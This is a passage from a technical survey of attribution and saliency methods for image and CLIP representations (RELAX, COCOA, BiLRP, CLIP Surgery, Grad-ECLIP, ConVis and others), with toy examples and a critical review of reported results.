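These results suggest that class maps for the cat/dog classifier on CLIP leave out much of the representation. Because the backbone is frozen, training the classifier doesn't push the representation of a cat on a sofa towards that of a cat in a tree. CLIP itself was trained on captions that might mention the sofa, the tree or the weather, rather than on a short list of classes. Hui and colleagues add that a network trained for less than one pass over its data doesn't show collapse on the training set, and developers often train this briefly on internet-scale collections.

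For a network trained end to end on cats and dogs, class maps should leave out less of the last layer, because that layer holds less unrelated content. The experiment with merged classes shows that the amount left out can still be large. Earlier layers keep more of the unrelated content. In Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet networks, irrelevant properties were easiest to decode at the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in the fully connected layers after it.

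The number and variety of classes also matter. DeiT was trained on ImageNet labels, yet its representation still carried far more information about position than an untrained copy's did. A developer who downloads such a model and replaces its 1,000-class head with a cat/dog head is back in the first situation, with a small head on a broad representation. Fine-tuning the whole backbone on cats and dogs would presumably move it towards the second, but how far probably depends on how long the training lasts.

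### How close anyone has come to measuring the omission

A direct measurement would require comparing what probes can decode from an image classifier's representation with what they can decode from its logits. The next step would be to check which properties missing from the logits are also missing from the class maps. None of the studies above does all of this.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *What do your logits know?*, though they studied models that answer written questions about images and did not use saliency maps. They asked the models for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" The models score every word they could write next, so the logits for "yes" and "no" resemble the output of a two-class head. The researchers then used probes to try to detect whether a photograph contained a person when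 the question was about something else.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe was right 94% of the time using the internal representation at the best layer. It was right 50% of the time, which is chance, using only the "yes" and "no" logits, 73% using roughly 70 logits, and 92% using several hundred. The "yes" and "no" logits therefore contained essentially no information about people that the probe could use, while several hundred logits contained almost as much as the best layer. This fits the contrast between a cat/dog head and an ImageNet head. But the extra logits correspond to words from a huge vocabulary rather than object classes, and part of the loss may occur before the final step, since the best layer need not be the last one.

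### Information that the classifier does not use

A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the classifier uses it, because the probe and the classifier's head have separate weights. The toy probe for h3 is perfect, yet changing h3 leaves both logits unchanged. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, which had not learned to use colour to classify images.

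They also separated the two questions in small networks that classified strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string contained an easy clue to the label, and the other half contained a difficult one. To see which clue a network relied on, they tested it on strings in which only one clue still predicted the label. A probe could read the easy clue fairly accurately even from networks for which that clue had been useless in training. The probe could read the difficult clue reliably only from networks that relied on it.

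Probes can also miss information that a network uses. If the network stores a property in a curved or overlapping form, a linear probe may not find it, but later nonlinear layers might use it.

For a linear head, a simple check is to move the representation along the probe's direction and see whether the class score changes. The result depends on how well that direction isolates the property being probed. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained position probes on one drawing style and applied them to the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, because part of what the probes had learned was specific to the style. A change in the "cat" logit along such a direction could therefore come mostly from the drawing style rather than the animal's position.

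## Can a map explain a representation without any class?

A linear probe can find only properties for which someone has collected labels. To see which regions of an image shape the whole representation, a user can apply an ordinary attribution method to the similarity between two representations instead of to a logit. The user then has to choose what to compare the image with.

### Similarity to the image itself

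A saliency map could explain any one of the 512 numbers in a 512-number representation, but nobody knows what most of these numbers stand for, and Crabbé and van der Schaar see no principled way to pick one. They also examined models trained to keep different factors of an image in different numbers. The interpretability of the maps for individual numbers seemed unrelated to how well training had separated the factors.

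They therefore combine the maps of all the numbers and weight each map by the number's own value, as they do with class maps and probabilities. A number that is zero for the image contributes nothing. If the attribution method is linear in the model, this weighted sum equals a single map of the target

g(x̃) = h(x)·h(x̃) = Σ_j h_j(x)·h_j(x̃),

where x is the original image and x̃ is an altered copy. The vector h(x) stays fixed while the method alters the image. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear in this sense. Grad-CAM isn't, because of its final ReLU.

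The toy image has the representation (1, 0.5, 1), so the target is h1 + 0.5·h2 + h3. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives

(0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 1),

and the fourth pixel, which every map for "cat" and "dog" left out, now has the highest score. The scores sum to 2.25. This is the squared length of the representation, 1² + 0.5² + 1², minus the target's value at the baseline, which is zero here. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this form of completeness holds whenever the underlying method is linear and complete.

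A high score means only that the pixel helps keep the representation from changing, so the map does not explain the classifier's decision. Pixel 3, for example, gets a positive score although it is evidence against "cat".

The map also doesn't show which property a region contributes. If the backbone listed h3 first and h1 last, the inner product for each altered image would not change, and neither would the map. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider this kind of invariance an advantage, since the order of the numbers is arbitrary. But it means pixel 4 gets a score of 1 whether h3 responds to water, snow or the photographer's watermark.

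The inner product also depends on constants that no classifier needs. Suppose the backbone added 5 to h3 for every image. A head could cancel this with its bias term and make the same predictions, but the map would become (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 6). Lerma and Lucas object to logits because equivalent models get different maps, and the same objection applies here.

### RELAX and its uncertainty estimates

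Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, compare the image with itself by masking it at random, as RISE does. For each mask, they compute the cosine similarity between the representation h of the full image and the representation h̄ of the masked one:

s(h, h̄) = h·h̄ / (‖h‖·‖h̄‖).

The score of pixel u is the average similarity, weighted by how visible the mask leaves the pixel:

R(u) = E[ s(h, h̄)·M(u) ].

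They chose the cosine partly because it has no settings to tune and partly because many backbones trained without labels already use it in training. It ignores the length of a representation, which they expect to matter less than its direction.

If each toy pixel stays visible half the time and a blank image is given a similarity of zero, the RELAX map is about (0.42, 0.42, 0.39, 0.45). A pixel with no effect on the representation would get 0.37. As with RISE, the scores are meaningful only relative to this baseline, and they are close together.

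Sampling error can therefore matter. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the estimated score of a pixel is within t of its true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of masks N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. But their formula gives a bound of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and a bound of 0.01 would take about 26,500. The typical error is probably smaller than this worst-case bound, but 0.03 is as large as some of the differences in the toy map.

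RELAX can show differences between backbones that a comparison of their accuracies would miss. For a photograph with one bird in the foreground and a less conspicuous one in the background, the maps for three widely used backbones all had high scores on the first bird, but their scores on the second differed.

RELAX also estimates how uncertain each score is:

U(u) = (1/N) · Σ (s_n − R(u))²·M_n(u).

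The idea is that hiding an informative region lowers the similarity by varying amounts. A variant called U-RELAX removes the uncertain parts of the map, which Wickstrøm and colleagues report makes it more faithful. However, the formula can give a nonzero U even when the similarity never varies. If the similarity were 0.9 for every mask and each pixel were visible half the time, R would be 0.45 and U about 0.10.

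Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, raise a different objection, that a pixel's score can be uncertain even when its importance is not. Suppose any score above 2 counts as important. Pixels with scores of 5.6 ± 1.2 and 5.6 ± 0.1 are then both certainly important, although the first score is more uncertain. REPEAT therefore runs RELAX ten times with new masks and, in each run, marks a pixel as important if its score is at least the average for that map. A pixel marked as important in a share p of the runs has an uncertainty of p(1 − p), which is largest when the pixel is marked in half of them.

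In practice, REPEAT also multiplies each mark by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in the map. This helps rank the important pixels, but it makes p harder to interpret. A pixel that passes the threshold in all ten runs with half the highest score gets p = 0.5, which is also the value for maximum uncertainty.

Only REPEAT's uncertainty maps passed a version of the randomisation test, which checks that the maps are less complex for a trained network than for a random one. A second test checked whether uncertainty was higher for satellite images than for everyday photographs like those the backbone was trained on. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, REPEAT scored 1.000 with ResNet-50 and 0.973 with a vision transformer. RELAX scored 0.000 with both, which means that it consistently gave the satellite images lower uncertainty than the photographs. Both tests assess the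 uncertainty estimates, so they don't establish that the importance maps are faithful.

### Similarity to chosen examples

Comparing an image only with itself leaves out questions such as why a picture of a dog resembles pictures of cats. Lin and colleagues also object that a region can raise an image's similarity to itself relative to meaningless noise, which is of little interest. In their method, COCOA (contrastive corpus attribution), the user supplies two sets of images. The corpus C contains examples of what the user wants to ask about, and the foil F contains examples to contrast them with. The target function is

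γ(x) = (1/|C|) · Σ_{c∈C} s(x, c) − (1/|F|) · Σ_{v∈F} s(x, v),

where s is again the cosine similarity.

Suppose the corpus is one image with the representation (1, 0, 1), and the foil is one image with (0, 1, 0). The toy image has a similarity of 0.94 to the corpus image and 0.33 to the foil, so γ is 0.61. Blackening either pixel 4 alone or pixels 1 and 2 together lowers γ to 0.19.

Lin and colleagues show that this target, γ, is the inner product of the image's representation, scaled to length 1, with a fixed direction that runs from the average foil representation to the average corpus representation. In effect, the user has built a new single-output head from examples instead of training. For the tiger in the cat/dog example, a corpus of lions, leopards and house cats with a foil of other animals would give a map for something close to "feline".

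How close the match is depends on the examples. If all the felines in the corpus are photographed in close-up and the other animals aren't, the direction also includes "close-up". In the toy example, the corpus image has high h1 and high h3, and the map can't show which one the user had in mind.

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on three networks. The first, SimCLR, learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. It was trained to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar representations, and different photographs dissimilar ones. The second, SimSiam, learned from CIFAR-10 in a similar way, but wasn't trained to give different photographs dissimilar representations. The third, a ResNet-18, was trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints. Each corpus contained 100 images of one class, and the foil contained 1,500 random training images.

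They then ran insertion and deletion tests with a linear classifier on the representation, tracking the probability it assigned to the corpus's class. All maps in the table except the random ones come from RISE-style masks. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Network | Image and corpus | RELAX | COCOA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
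| SimCLR | same class | 0.396 / 0.160 | 0.456 / 0.126 | 0.269 / 0.268 |
| SimSiam | same class | 0.630 / 0.283 | 0.663 / 0.256 | 0.329 / 0.329 |
| X-ray network | same class | 0.704 / 0.600 | 0.840 / 0.415 | 0.624 / 0.629 |
| SimCLR | different classes | 0.0004 / 0.0005 | 0.0010 / 0.0004 | 0.0005 / 0.0005 |
| SimSiam | different classes | 0.039 / 0.080 | 0.107 / 0.031 | 0.070 / 0.070 |
| X-ray network | different classes | 0.330 / 0.433 | 0.590 / 0.181 | 0.406 / 0.407 |

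When the image and corpus shared a class, RELAX did fairly well, because whatever makes a dog's representation resemble itself usually also makes it resemble other dogs. When the classes differed, RELAX did worse than a random map, as expected, because it highlights the dog even when the corpus contains cats. COCOA beat both RELAX and the random map in every row. When Integrated Gradients replaced the masks, COCOA lost to the kind of target RELAX uses only on insertion for SimSiam with a shared class (0.386 against 0.403).

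In the SimCLR test with different classes, COCOA's insertion score was double the random map's, but it was still a probability of only 0.1%, so the highlighted pixels came nowhere near making the classifier treat the image like the corpus. Each corpus in the test also corresponds to one class. The test therefore shows that COCOA can recover something like a class map from examples, but not that it works for a property without a class.

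Lin and colleagues also used COCOA to study rotated and otherwise altered photographs, with the original photograph as the corpus. For an English springer spaniel, the map highlighted the dog's face in every version that the classifier labeled correctly. When they rotated the picture by 90°, the classifier labeled it a llama, and the map highlighted the dog's body.

The COCOA paper acknowledges that the method can't explain a corpus the model has learned nothing about. Software will still return a map, because two sets of images almost always have different average representations. A developer could first train a linear probe to check whether the representation separates the corpus from the foil. With CLIP, a caption can replace the corpus images.

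### The strongest pattern in the feature maps

A map can also be made without a comparison. *Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes the principal components of a convolutional layer's feature maps, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation. It uses the first component as the channel weights for a map built as in CAM. The method uses no gradient or class score, so a mistake by the network's final layers doesn't affect the map.

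The 2×2 example that illustrated CAM shows the drawback of leaving out the class. Channel A has a 1 in the top-left cell, and channel B has a 2 in the bottom-right cell. Eigen-CAM arranges these values in a table with a row for each cell and a column for each channel, and finds the direction with the largest values. That direction is channel B alone, so the map has a 2 in the bottom-right cell, which is the only cell that counts against "cat", and zeros elsewhere.

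Eigen-CAM therefore shows where activity is strong. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contributions to the class prediction. In one example in *CAManim* (2023), Eigen-CAM highlighted a dog when the class of interest was the cat in the same picture. A second component might show the cat, but the user has to work out which component belongs to which object. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* instead makes a separate map for each principal component of a layer.

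Later variants compute the components differently. *KPCA-CAM* (Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of principal component analysis that can capture nonlinear relationships. Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024) argue in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* that Eigen-CAM loses spatial relationships when it flattens the grid into a table. They apply a Tucker decomposition directly to the three-dimensional block of channels, rows and columns, then take the absolute value of the weighted sum. A second version adds the maps of all the components, each weighted by its strength relative to the first. In the 2×2 example, this would add a value of 0.5 in the top-left cell.

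On five backbones trained without labels, the maps overlapped the outlines of objects in photographs by 21–26% for Eigen-CAM and 28–40% for the Tucker map. On a ResNet-50 classifier, showing the network only what the map highlighted lowered the probability of the correct class by 38.5% with Eigen-CAM, 16.9% with the Tucker map and 13.0% with Grad-CAM. It isn't clear that the decomposition caused the improvement over Eigen-CAM, because a full Tucker decomposition normally gets its channel weights from the same flattened table. The absolute value or other details of the software may explain part of the gain.

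Bouayed and colleagues suggest that the maps reflect what a network was trained to do. In a photograph of a gymnast, the maps of classifiers highlighted the gymnast and the balance beam, while the maps of backbones trained without labels also highlighted the crowd. Such training rewards telling photographs apart, and the crowd helps with that. But they also report that the Tucker maps of the ResNet-50 classifier highlight the crowd, so the example is weak evidence. A highlighted crowd also doesn't show whether the network represents people, seats or just a busy texture.

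### Which parts of two images match?

RELAX and COCOA score the regions of one image. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, point out that a similarity arises from two images together, so the natural thing to score is a pair of regions, one from each. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to every number in the representation, for both images, and multiplies the results:

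BiLRP(x, x′) = Σ_m LRP(h_m, x) ⊗ LRP(h_m, x′).

The symbol ⊗ means that every pixel score of the first image is multiplied by every pixel score of the second.

For example, BiLRP can compare the toy image with a second image (1, 0, 0, 1), whose representation is (1, 0, 1). The inner product of the two representations is 2. In the toy image, h1 comes from pixels 1 and 2 in equal parts, and in the second image it comes entirely from pixel 1. BiLRP therefore gives 0.5 to each of the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 1). In both images, h3 comes from pixel 4, so the pair (4, 4) gets 1. All other pairs get zero, so the scores add up to 2. The scores always add up to the similarity if the network uses ReLUs and has no bias terms.

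If the second image is the toy image itself, summing each pixel's pair scores gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 1) again, which is Crabbé and van der Schaar's map. BiLRP splits that map further according to what each pixel matches.

The extra detail takes a lot of computation. Two images of 128×128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of pixels, so Eberle and colleagues group the pixels into patches and draw lines between matching patches. They also have to run LRP on each image once for every number in the representation, so they reduced VGG-16's representation to 100 numbers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a related method that averages slopes along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, and reports that BiLRP now also works on models that compare texts.

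Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP against a known answer by training a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP recovered the matching pairs better than three simpler methods. On photographs, it revealed some surprising matches by VGG-16. The network matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head, and it based the similarity of another pair of photographs on a small white calf at the side of the picture instead of the two large animals.

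They also used BiLRP to compare two layers of VGG-16 on pairs of faces. Similarity in the last feature layer came almost entirely from the eyes or nose, while an intermediate layer matched many parts of the face. From these maps, before any classifier had been trained for the new task, they suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to recognise people. Linear classifiers trained to identify 605 people then supported this, reaching 62% accuracy with the intermediate layer and 19% with the last one.

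### Shortcuts inside pretrained backbones

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in backbones trained without class labels, where a single shortcut can affect every classifier later built on the backbone. Researchers call models that give the right answer for the wrong reason "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his questioner. A version of the study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

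The first backbone was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions. A classifier on top of it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The X-rays came from two collections, one of which contained only patients without COVID-19. On the other, more varied collection, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier gave a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. That percentage is imprecise because it is based on only 25 X-rays.

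BiLRP suggested that the similarity between X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from written annotations that appeared in both pictures. Finding this didn't require the classifier or any record of where the X-rays came from.

Kauffmann and colleagues then examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a backbone trained, much like SimCLR, on altered versions of photographs. CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner of the pictures, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. In photographs of fish that also showed people, all three matched the people rather than the fish.

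To measure the consequences, they trained linear classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifier with a logo added to every picture, and the fish classifier on pictures with people in them, with the classes rebalanced. In both tests, the shortcut no longer helped to predict the class. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Backbone | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
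|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The pattern fits the maps well for trucks, where only CLIP lost much accuracy. For fish, the backbone trained on labels lost 2 points, nearly as much as CLIP, so some of the loss is probably because the pictures are harder to classify.

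The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed at about 85%. Because they changed the backbone, other classifiers built on it could also become more accurate, though one that needs to read signs would presumably become less accurate.

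They blame the training procedures more than the data. Captions often name the people in a picture or repeat text visible in it, so CLIP benefits from representing faces and text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops.

The same approach works for an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an image is and also involves no class. One simple detector of manufacturing defects compares the pixels of a new photograph with those of its nearest neighbours among photographs of intact products. LRP showed that part of its score came from fine detail in the background. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all images first almost eliminated the resulting loss in overall performance.

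These results are more encouraging than earlier tests in which maps failed to reveal shortcuts that users did not already suspect. If a shared annotation drives the similarity, the pairs with the highest similarity under a backbone are likely to contain it, so a user may come across it without looking for it. But Kauffmann and colleagues show only a few selected pairs and did not test whether other people would notice the problem.

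Someone also has to interpret what the map highlights. BiLRP connected two patches that contained writing, and the researchers labeled the match "text". But the backbone might have responded to particular letters, a typeface that one hospital uses, or any small white marks on a dark background. The lines between the patches would look the same in each case.

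## Can a written phrase take the place of a class?

With CLIP, a user can name a property in words instead of collecting example images or guessing what a highlighted patch stands for. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so the similarity between an image and a phrase is a single number. That similarity can serve as the target function for a phrase such as "feline", even if no head has a class for it.

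### From a phrase to a target function

The target function is the cosine similarity between the image's representation and a vector t, the representation of the phrase. RELAX uses the same measure to compare an image with itself. Because the phrase stays fixed, t acts like a row of weights in a head, and gradient and perturbation methods need no other change. For example, *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) takes the absolute gradient of this similarity with respect to each pixel, much as Simonyan and colleagues did with class scores. It compares the maps of five models that match images with text.

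Suppose the toy model had a text network that represents "water" as (0, 0, 1). The toy image, represented as (1, 0.5, 1), then has a cosine similarity of 0.67 to "water". Blackening the fourth pixel lowers this to 0, as it should. But blackening the first two pixels raises it to 0.89, because the cosine measures how much of the whole representation points towards "water", and removing other content increases that share. Those two pixels therefore count as evidence against "water", although they have no effect on h3.

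A phrase can take the place of a class when CLIP classifies without a trained head. CLIP compares the image with one phrase per class and picks the most similar, so a map for the phrase explains a score that decides the label. With a trained head, the embedding of the phrase "cat" and the head's weights for "cat" are different vectors, so their maps can differ. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) shows phrase maps for scans that a linear classifier has labelled. It warns that maps for prompts such as "pituitary, medical image" explain the image's similarity to the prompt, not the classifier's score.

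### COCOA with captions

COCOA's target is the similarity to a corpus minus the similarity to a foil, and it also works with captions in place of images. Lin and colleagues used the caption "This is a photo of a P" as the corpus, where P is the object of interest. For the foil, they used either the same caption with another object or one such caption for each of the other classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

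They computed the maps with RISE, using 20,000 masks. A user who stores the 20,000 representations can compute a map for any other phrase without running the image network again, as with classes.

In a photograph with a bicycle and a car, the maps highlighted whichever one the caption named. In a mountain landscape, a map of the image's similarity to itself spread over both the mountain and the clouds, while COCOA isolated either one by contrasting its caption with the other's. The captions for "zebra" and "stripes" both located the zebras, which is correct but doesn't show whether CLIP recognises the animal by its stripes. Lin and colleagues show only a few pictures and no scores for this version of the method.

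### Repairing CLIP's own similarity maps

Another kind of map takes much less computation because it needs only one forward pass. A CLIP vision transformer has a token for every image patch, and the cosine between each token and the phrase gives a grid of similarities. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that these grids tend to score the background higher than the named object. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, the average score for CLIP ViT-B/16 was 20 percentage points lower on the named object than on the background. The maps also had bright spots in irrelevant places, and much the same spots appeared when the text was an empty string.

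The remedy, CLIP Surgery, has two parts. The first changes the attention layers. Normally an attention layer compares each token's "query" with the "keys" of all tokens to set how much of each token's "value" to pass on to it. CLIP Surgery compares values with values instead, so each token receives information mainly from tokens that resemble it. This happens in a second path that starts at the seventh block, runs alongside the original network and skips the feed-forward layers.

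The second part removes what the labels have in common. It averages each patch's match with all the labels, giving more weight to labels that fit the image well, and subtracts this average from the match with each label. If the user supplies only one phrase, it subtracts the patch's match with the empty string instead. This subtraction serves a similar purpose to COCOA's foil.

On PASCAL Context, another dataset with outlined objects, the new attention raised the overlap between maps and outlines from 15.8% to 43.5%, and the subtraction raised it to 46.3%, so most of the improvement comes from altering the network. Li and colleagues consider the result an explanation of the original CLIP because they add no parameters and do no training. That is doubtful, because CLIP computes its similarity score along the original path. The altered path may locate an object well without showing what raised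 the score.

### Following gradients from the similarity

*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted Score-CAM to CLIP. The convolutional version of CLIP it used has 3,072 channels in its last layer, so Score-CAM needs over 3,000 forward passes per map. gScoreCAM runs one backward pass from the image-text similarity, keeps the 300 channels with the largest average gradient, and applies Score-CAM to those. It ran about eight times faster than Score-CAM, with similar accuracy.

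On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, a box drawn around gScoreCAM's brightest region matched the object's true box 20.8% of the time. HilaCAM, a relevance method, reached 12.8% on a transformer version of CLIP. Choosing gScoreCAM's 300 channels at random instead of by gradient still gave 18.6%, so the gradients contribute only a small part of the accuracy. Testing each channel with a masked image seems to matter more.

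Grad-ECLIP, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, is a class activation method for transformers. The score of patch i is

H_i = ReLU( Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic ),

where v_ic is channel c of the patch's value in the last attention layer and w_c is the slope of the similarity with respect to channel c of that layer's output for the class token. The factor λ_i measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a patch with values (2, 1), slopes (0.5, −0.2) and λ = 0.8, the score is 0.8·(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The network's real attention weights would be the natural choice for λ, but Zhao and colleagues found them so concentrated on a few patches that the maps were nearly empty.

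Zhao and colleagues criticise maps like those of CLIP Surgery because the highlighted features may not contribute to the final score. Their method, Grad-ECLIP, partly addresses this by using gradients, but it also alters the network by merging the last layer's attention heads into one. When they kept the original heads, the maps also highlighted some of the object's surroundings. CLIP may use those surroundings, in which case the map from the merged head leaves out evidence.

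*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) also relies on gradients. It computes the slope of the similarity with respect to every attention weight, sets negative slopes to zero, and averages over heads and tokens to get one score per patch. It repeats this for every layer and averages the maps. Unlike the relevance methods for transformers, LeGrad doesn't multiply the slopes by the attention weights. If two patches both have a slope of 2 but attention weights of 0.3 and 0.01, they both score 2, instead of 0.6 and 0.02. The map therefore shows where more attention would raise the similarity, including at patches that get almost no attention.

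### How well do the maps find objects?

The table gives localisation scores in percent. "Overlap" is the same measure as in the comparison with radiologists, and "peak" is the pointing game scored against the object's outline instead of a box. ImageNet-S consists of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects.

| Test and backbone | Grad-CAM | gScoreCAM | CLIP Surgery | Grad-ECLIP | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
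| VOC 2012 overlap, CLIP ResNet-50 | 22.9 | 48.5 | 53.9 | – | – |
| VOC 2012 overlap, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 17.9 | 11.3 | 55.8 | – | – |
| ImageNet-S peak, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 18.5 | – | 57.6 | 89.0 | – |
| ImageNet-S overlap, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 12.5 | – | 34.7 | 28.7 | – |
| ImageNet-S overlap, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 44.5 | – | – | – | 58.7 |
| OpenImagesV7 overlap at labelled points, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 8.7 | – | – | – | 48.4 |

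Only numbers in the same row are comparable. Grad-CAM's overlap on ImageNet-S is 12.5% in one comparison and 44.5% in another because the two used different CLIP weights, images and scoring details. In each test, the inventors of one of the methods also ran the comparison. The new methods still beat Grad-CAM by wide margins on transformers, except gScoreCAM, which works well only on the convolutional backbone.

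Whether CLIP Surgery or Grad-ECLIP scores better depends on the metric. CLIP Surgery assigns nearly equal values across the whole object, which raises its overlap score, while Grad-ECLIP's highest value falls on the object far more often.

Zhao and colleagues measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests that tracked how often CLIP picked the right ImageNet class. Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery scored almost the same on insertion (0.384 and 0.383), but Grad-ECLIP did better on deletion (0.246 against 0.312, where lower is better). A method can also be much better at localisation without being more faithful. On OpenImagesV7, LeGrad's overlap was five times that of TextSpan, an earlier method that traces a phrase through CLIP's layers (48.4% against 9.4%), but the two were practically equal when Bousselham and colleagues removed pixels in order of saliency. Part of the gap in overlap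 is probably due to the fixed threshold that turns each map into an outline, which lowers the scores of maps with a few very bright spots.

Grad-ECLIP takes about 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 2.9 seconds for CLIP Surgery and 6.2 for RISE. Its maps may also help people predict CLIP's behaviour. Thirty-four participants judged which of two captions CLIP would match more closely with an image. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them, but the images with maps always came second, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

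Newer methods work with groups of patches or individual words. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) groups related patches into clusters, weakens the network's attention to one cluster at a time, and uses the fall in similarity as the cluster's score. This perturbation method doesn't change the pixels, so it adds no grey squares or false edges. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) scores pairs of a word and a patch, or of two patches, much as BiLRP scores pairs of patches from two images. The user can select one word and see which patches it interacts with. In a picture with a clock and a sign, a patch containing part of a written word interacted strongly with another patch of that word and with "town" in the caption, which suggests that CLIP partly used the text on the sign to match the caption.

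### ConVis, step by step

Giulivi and Boracchi propose Concept Visualization (ConVis), a method that uses neither gradients nor masks. It takes its vocabulary from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts, defines each concept, and links concepts by "is a" relations, such as "a banana is a fruit".

ConVis passes each concept's definition, rather than its name, to CLIP's text network. This separates different meanings of a word. For example, WordNet has one concept for a car with an engine and another for a railway car, each with its own definition.

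A crop of plain blue sky contains little detail, so its similarity to every definition may be low, including the definition of "sky". ConVis therefore scores a concept by its rank instead of its similarity. The score is the share of the vocabulary's concepts, about 7,000, whose definitions are less similar to the crop. If 6,300 of 7,000 definitions are less similar to the crop than the definition of "sky" is, the score for "sky" is 0.9.

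A map for "fruit" should also highlight bananas, so ConVis computes the rank score for every concept that is a kind of fruit and keeps the highest score.

ConVis moves across the image in steps of 16 pixels. At each position, it crops a 64×64-pixel square and a 128×128-pixel square, runs both through CLIP's image network, and computes the score from the average of the two representations.

**Averaging.** Each pixel's saliency is the average score of the crops that contain it.

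An image of about 300,000 pixels needs roughly 2,300 crops. Making a map took 4 seconds for "dog" and 14 seconds for the broadest concept in the vocabulary.

Taking the maximum inflates the scores of broad concepts. The broadest concept includes the whole vocabulary, and some concept ranks first for any crop, so every crop scores almost exactly 1 and the map is uniformly bright. If a concept had 100 sub-concepts with random ranks, the highest would average 0.99. The effect is smaller in practice because the ranks of similar concepts tend to rise and fall together, but a bright region for "animal" is still weaker evidence than an equally bright region for "tiger".

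### How ConVis performed

On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, a box drawn from the ConVis map matched the bird's true box in 76.2% of the images. The original class activation map reached 73.2%, and Hide-and-Seek, a 2017 training method unrelated to Tokas and Nair's Hide-and-Seek, reached 78.1%. The other methods explained classifiers trained on the species in CUB, while ConVis needed no such training.

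ConVis made every map for the single concept "bird", while the other methods made maps for the correct species, which makes the comparison less direct. Giulivi and Boracchi consider it fair because the test doesn't penalise a classifier for naming the wrong species. But a species map might rightly concentrate on a distinctive head or wing, and a box drawn from that map would fit the whole bird poorly. The result is good evidence that ConVis can find birds, but it provides little evidence about properties that no class covers.

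They also tested whether the rank score separates related images from unrelated ones. Each of six tests used the score to distinguish ImageNet photographs of one broad concept, such as fruit, from photographs of another, such as musical instruments. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ConVis scored between 0.862 and 0.997. It was best or tied for best in five tests, and scored slightly below a logit-based method when distinguishing garments from furniture. Taking the maximum over sub-concepts helped most with hoofed animals against bears, raising the result from 0.743 to 0.956. These results support using definitions and sub-concepts, but they are based on scores for whole photographs, so they don't show whether the maps highlight the right regions.

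In a user study, 18 students with a background in AI tried to choose the right captions for photographs they could not see. They could look up the maps for all the concepts by searching or browsing the WordNet hierarchy. Each student had four photographs, with four possible captions for each. Together they chose correctly 55 out of 72 times (76.4%), compared with 25% expected by chance.

The students clearly learned something about the photographs. But the three wrong captions came from unrelated photographs, so recognising one object, such as a zebra, would often have been enough to choose the right caption. No comparison group saw only the names of the highest-scoring concepts, so the heatmaps may have added little to the names.

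### What does a ConVis map explain?

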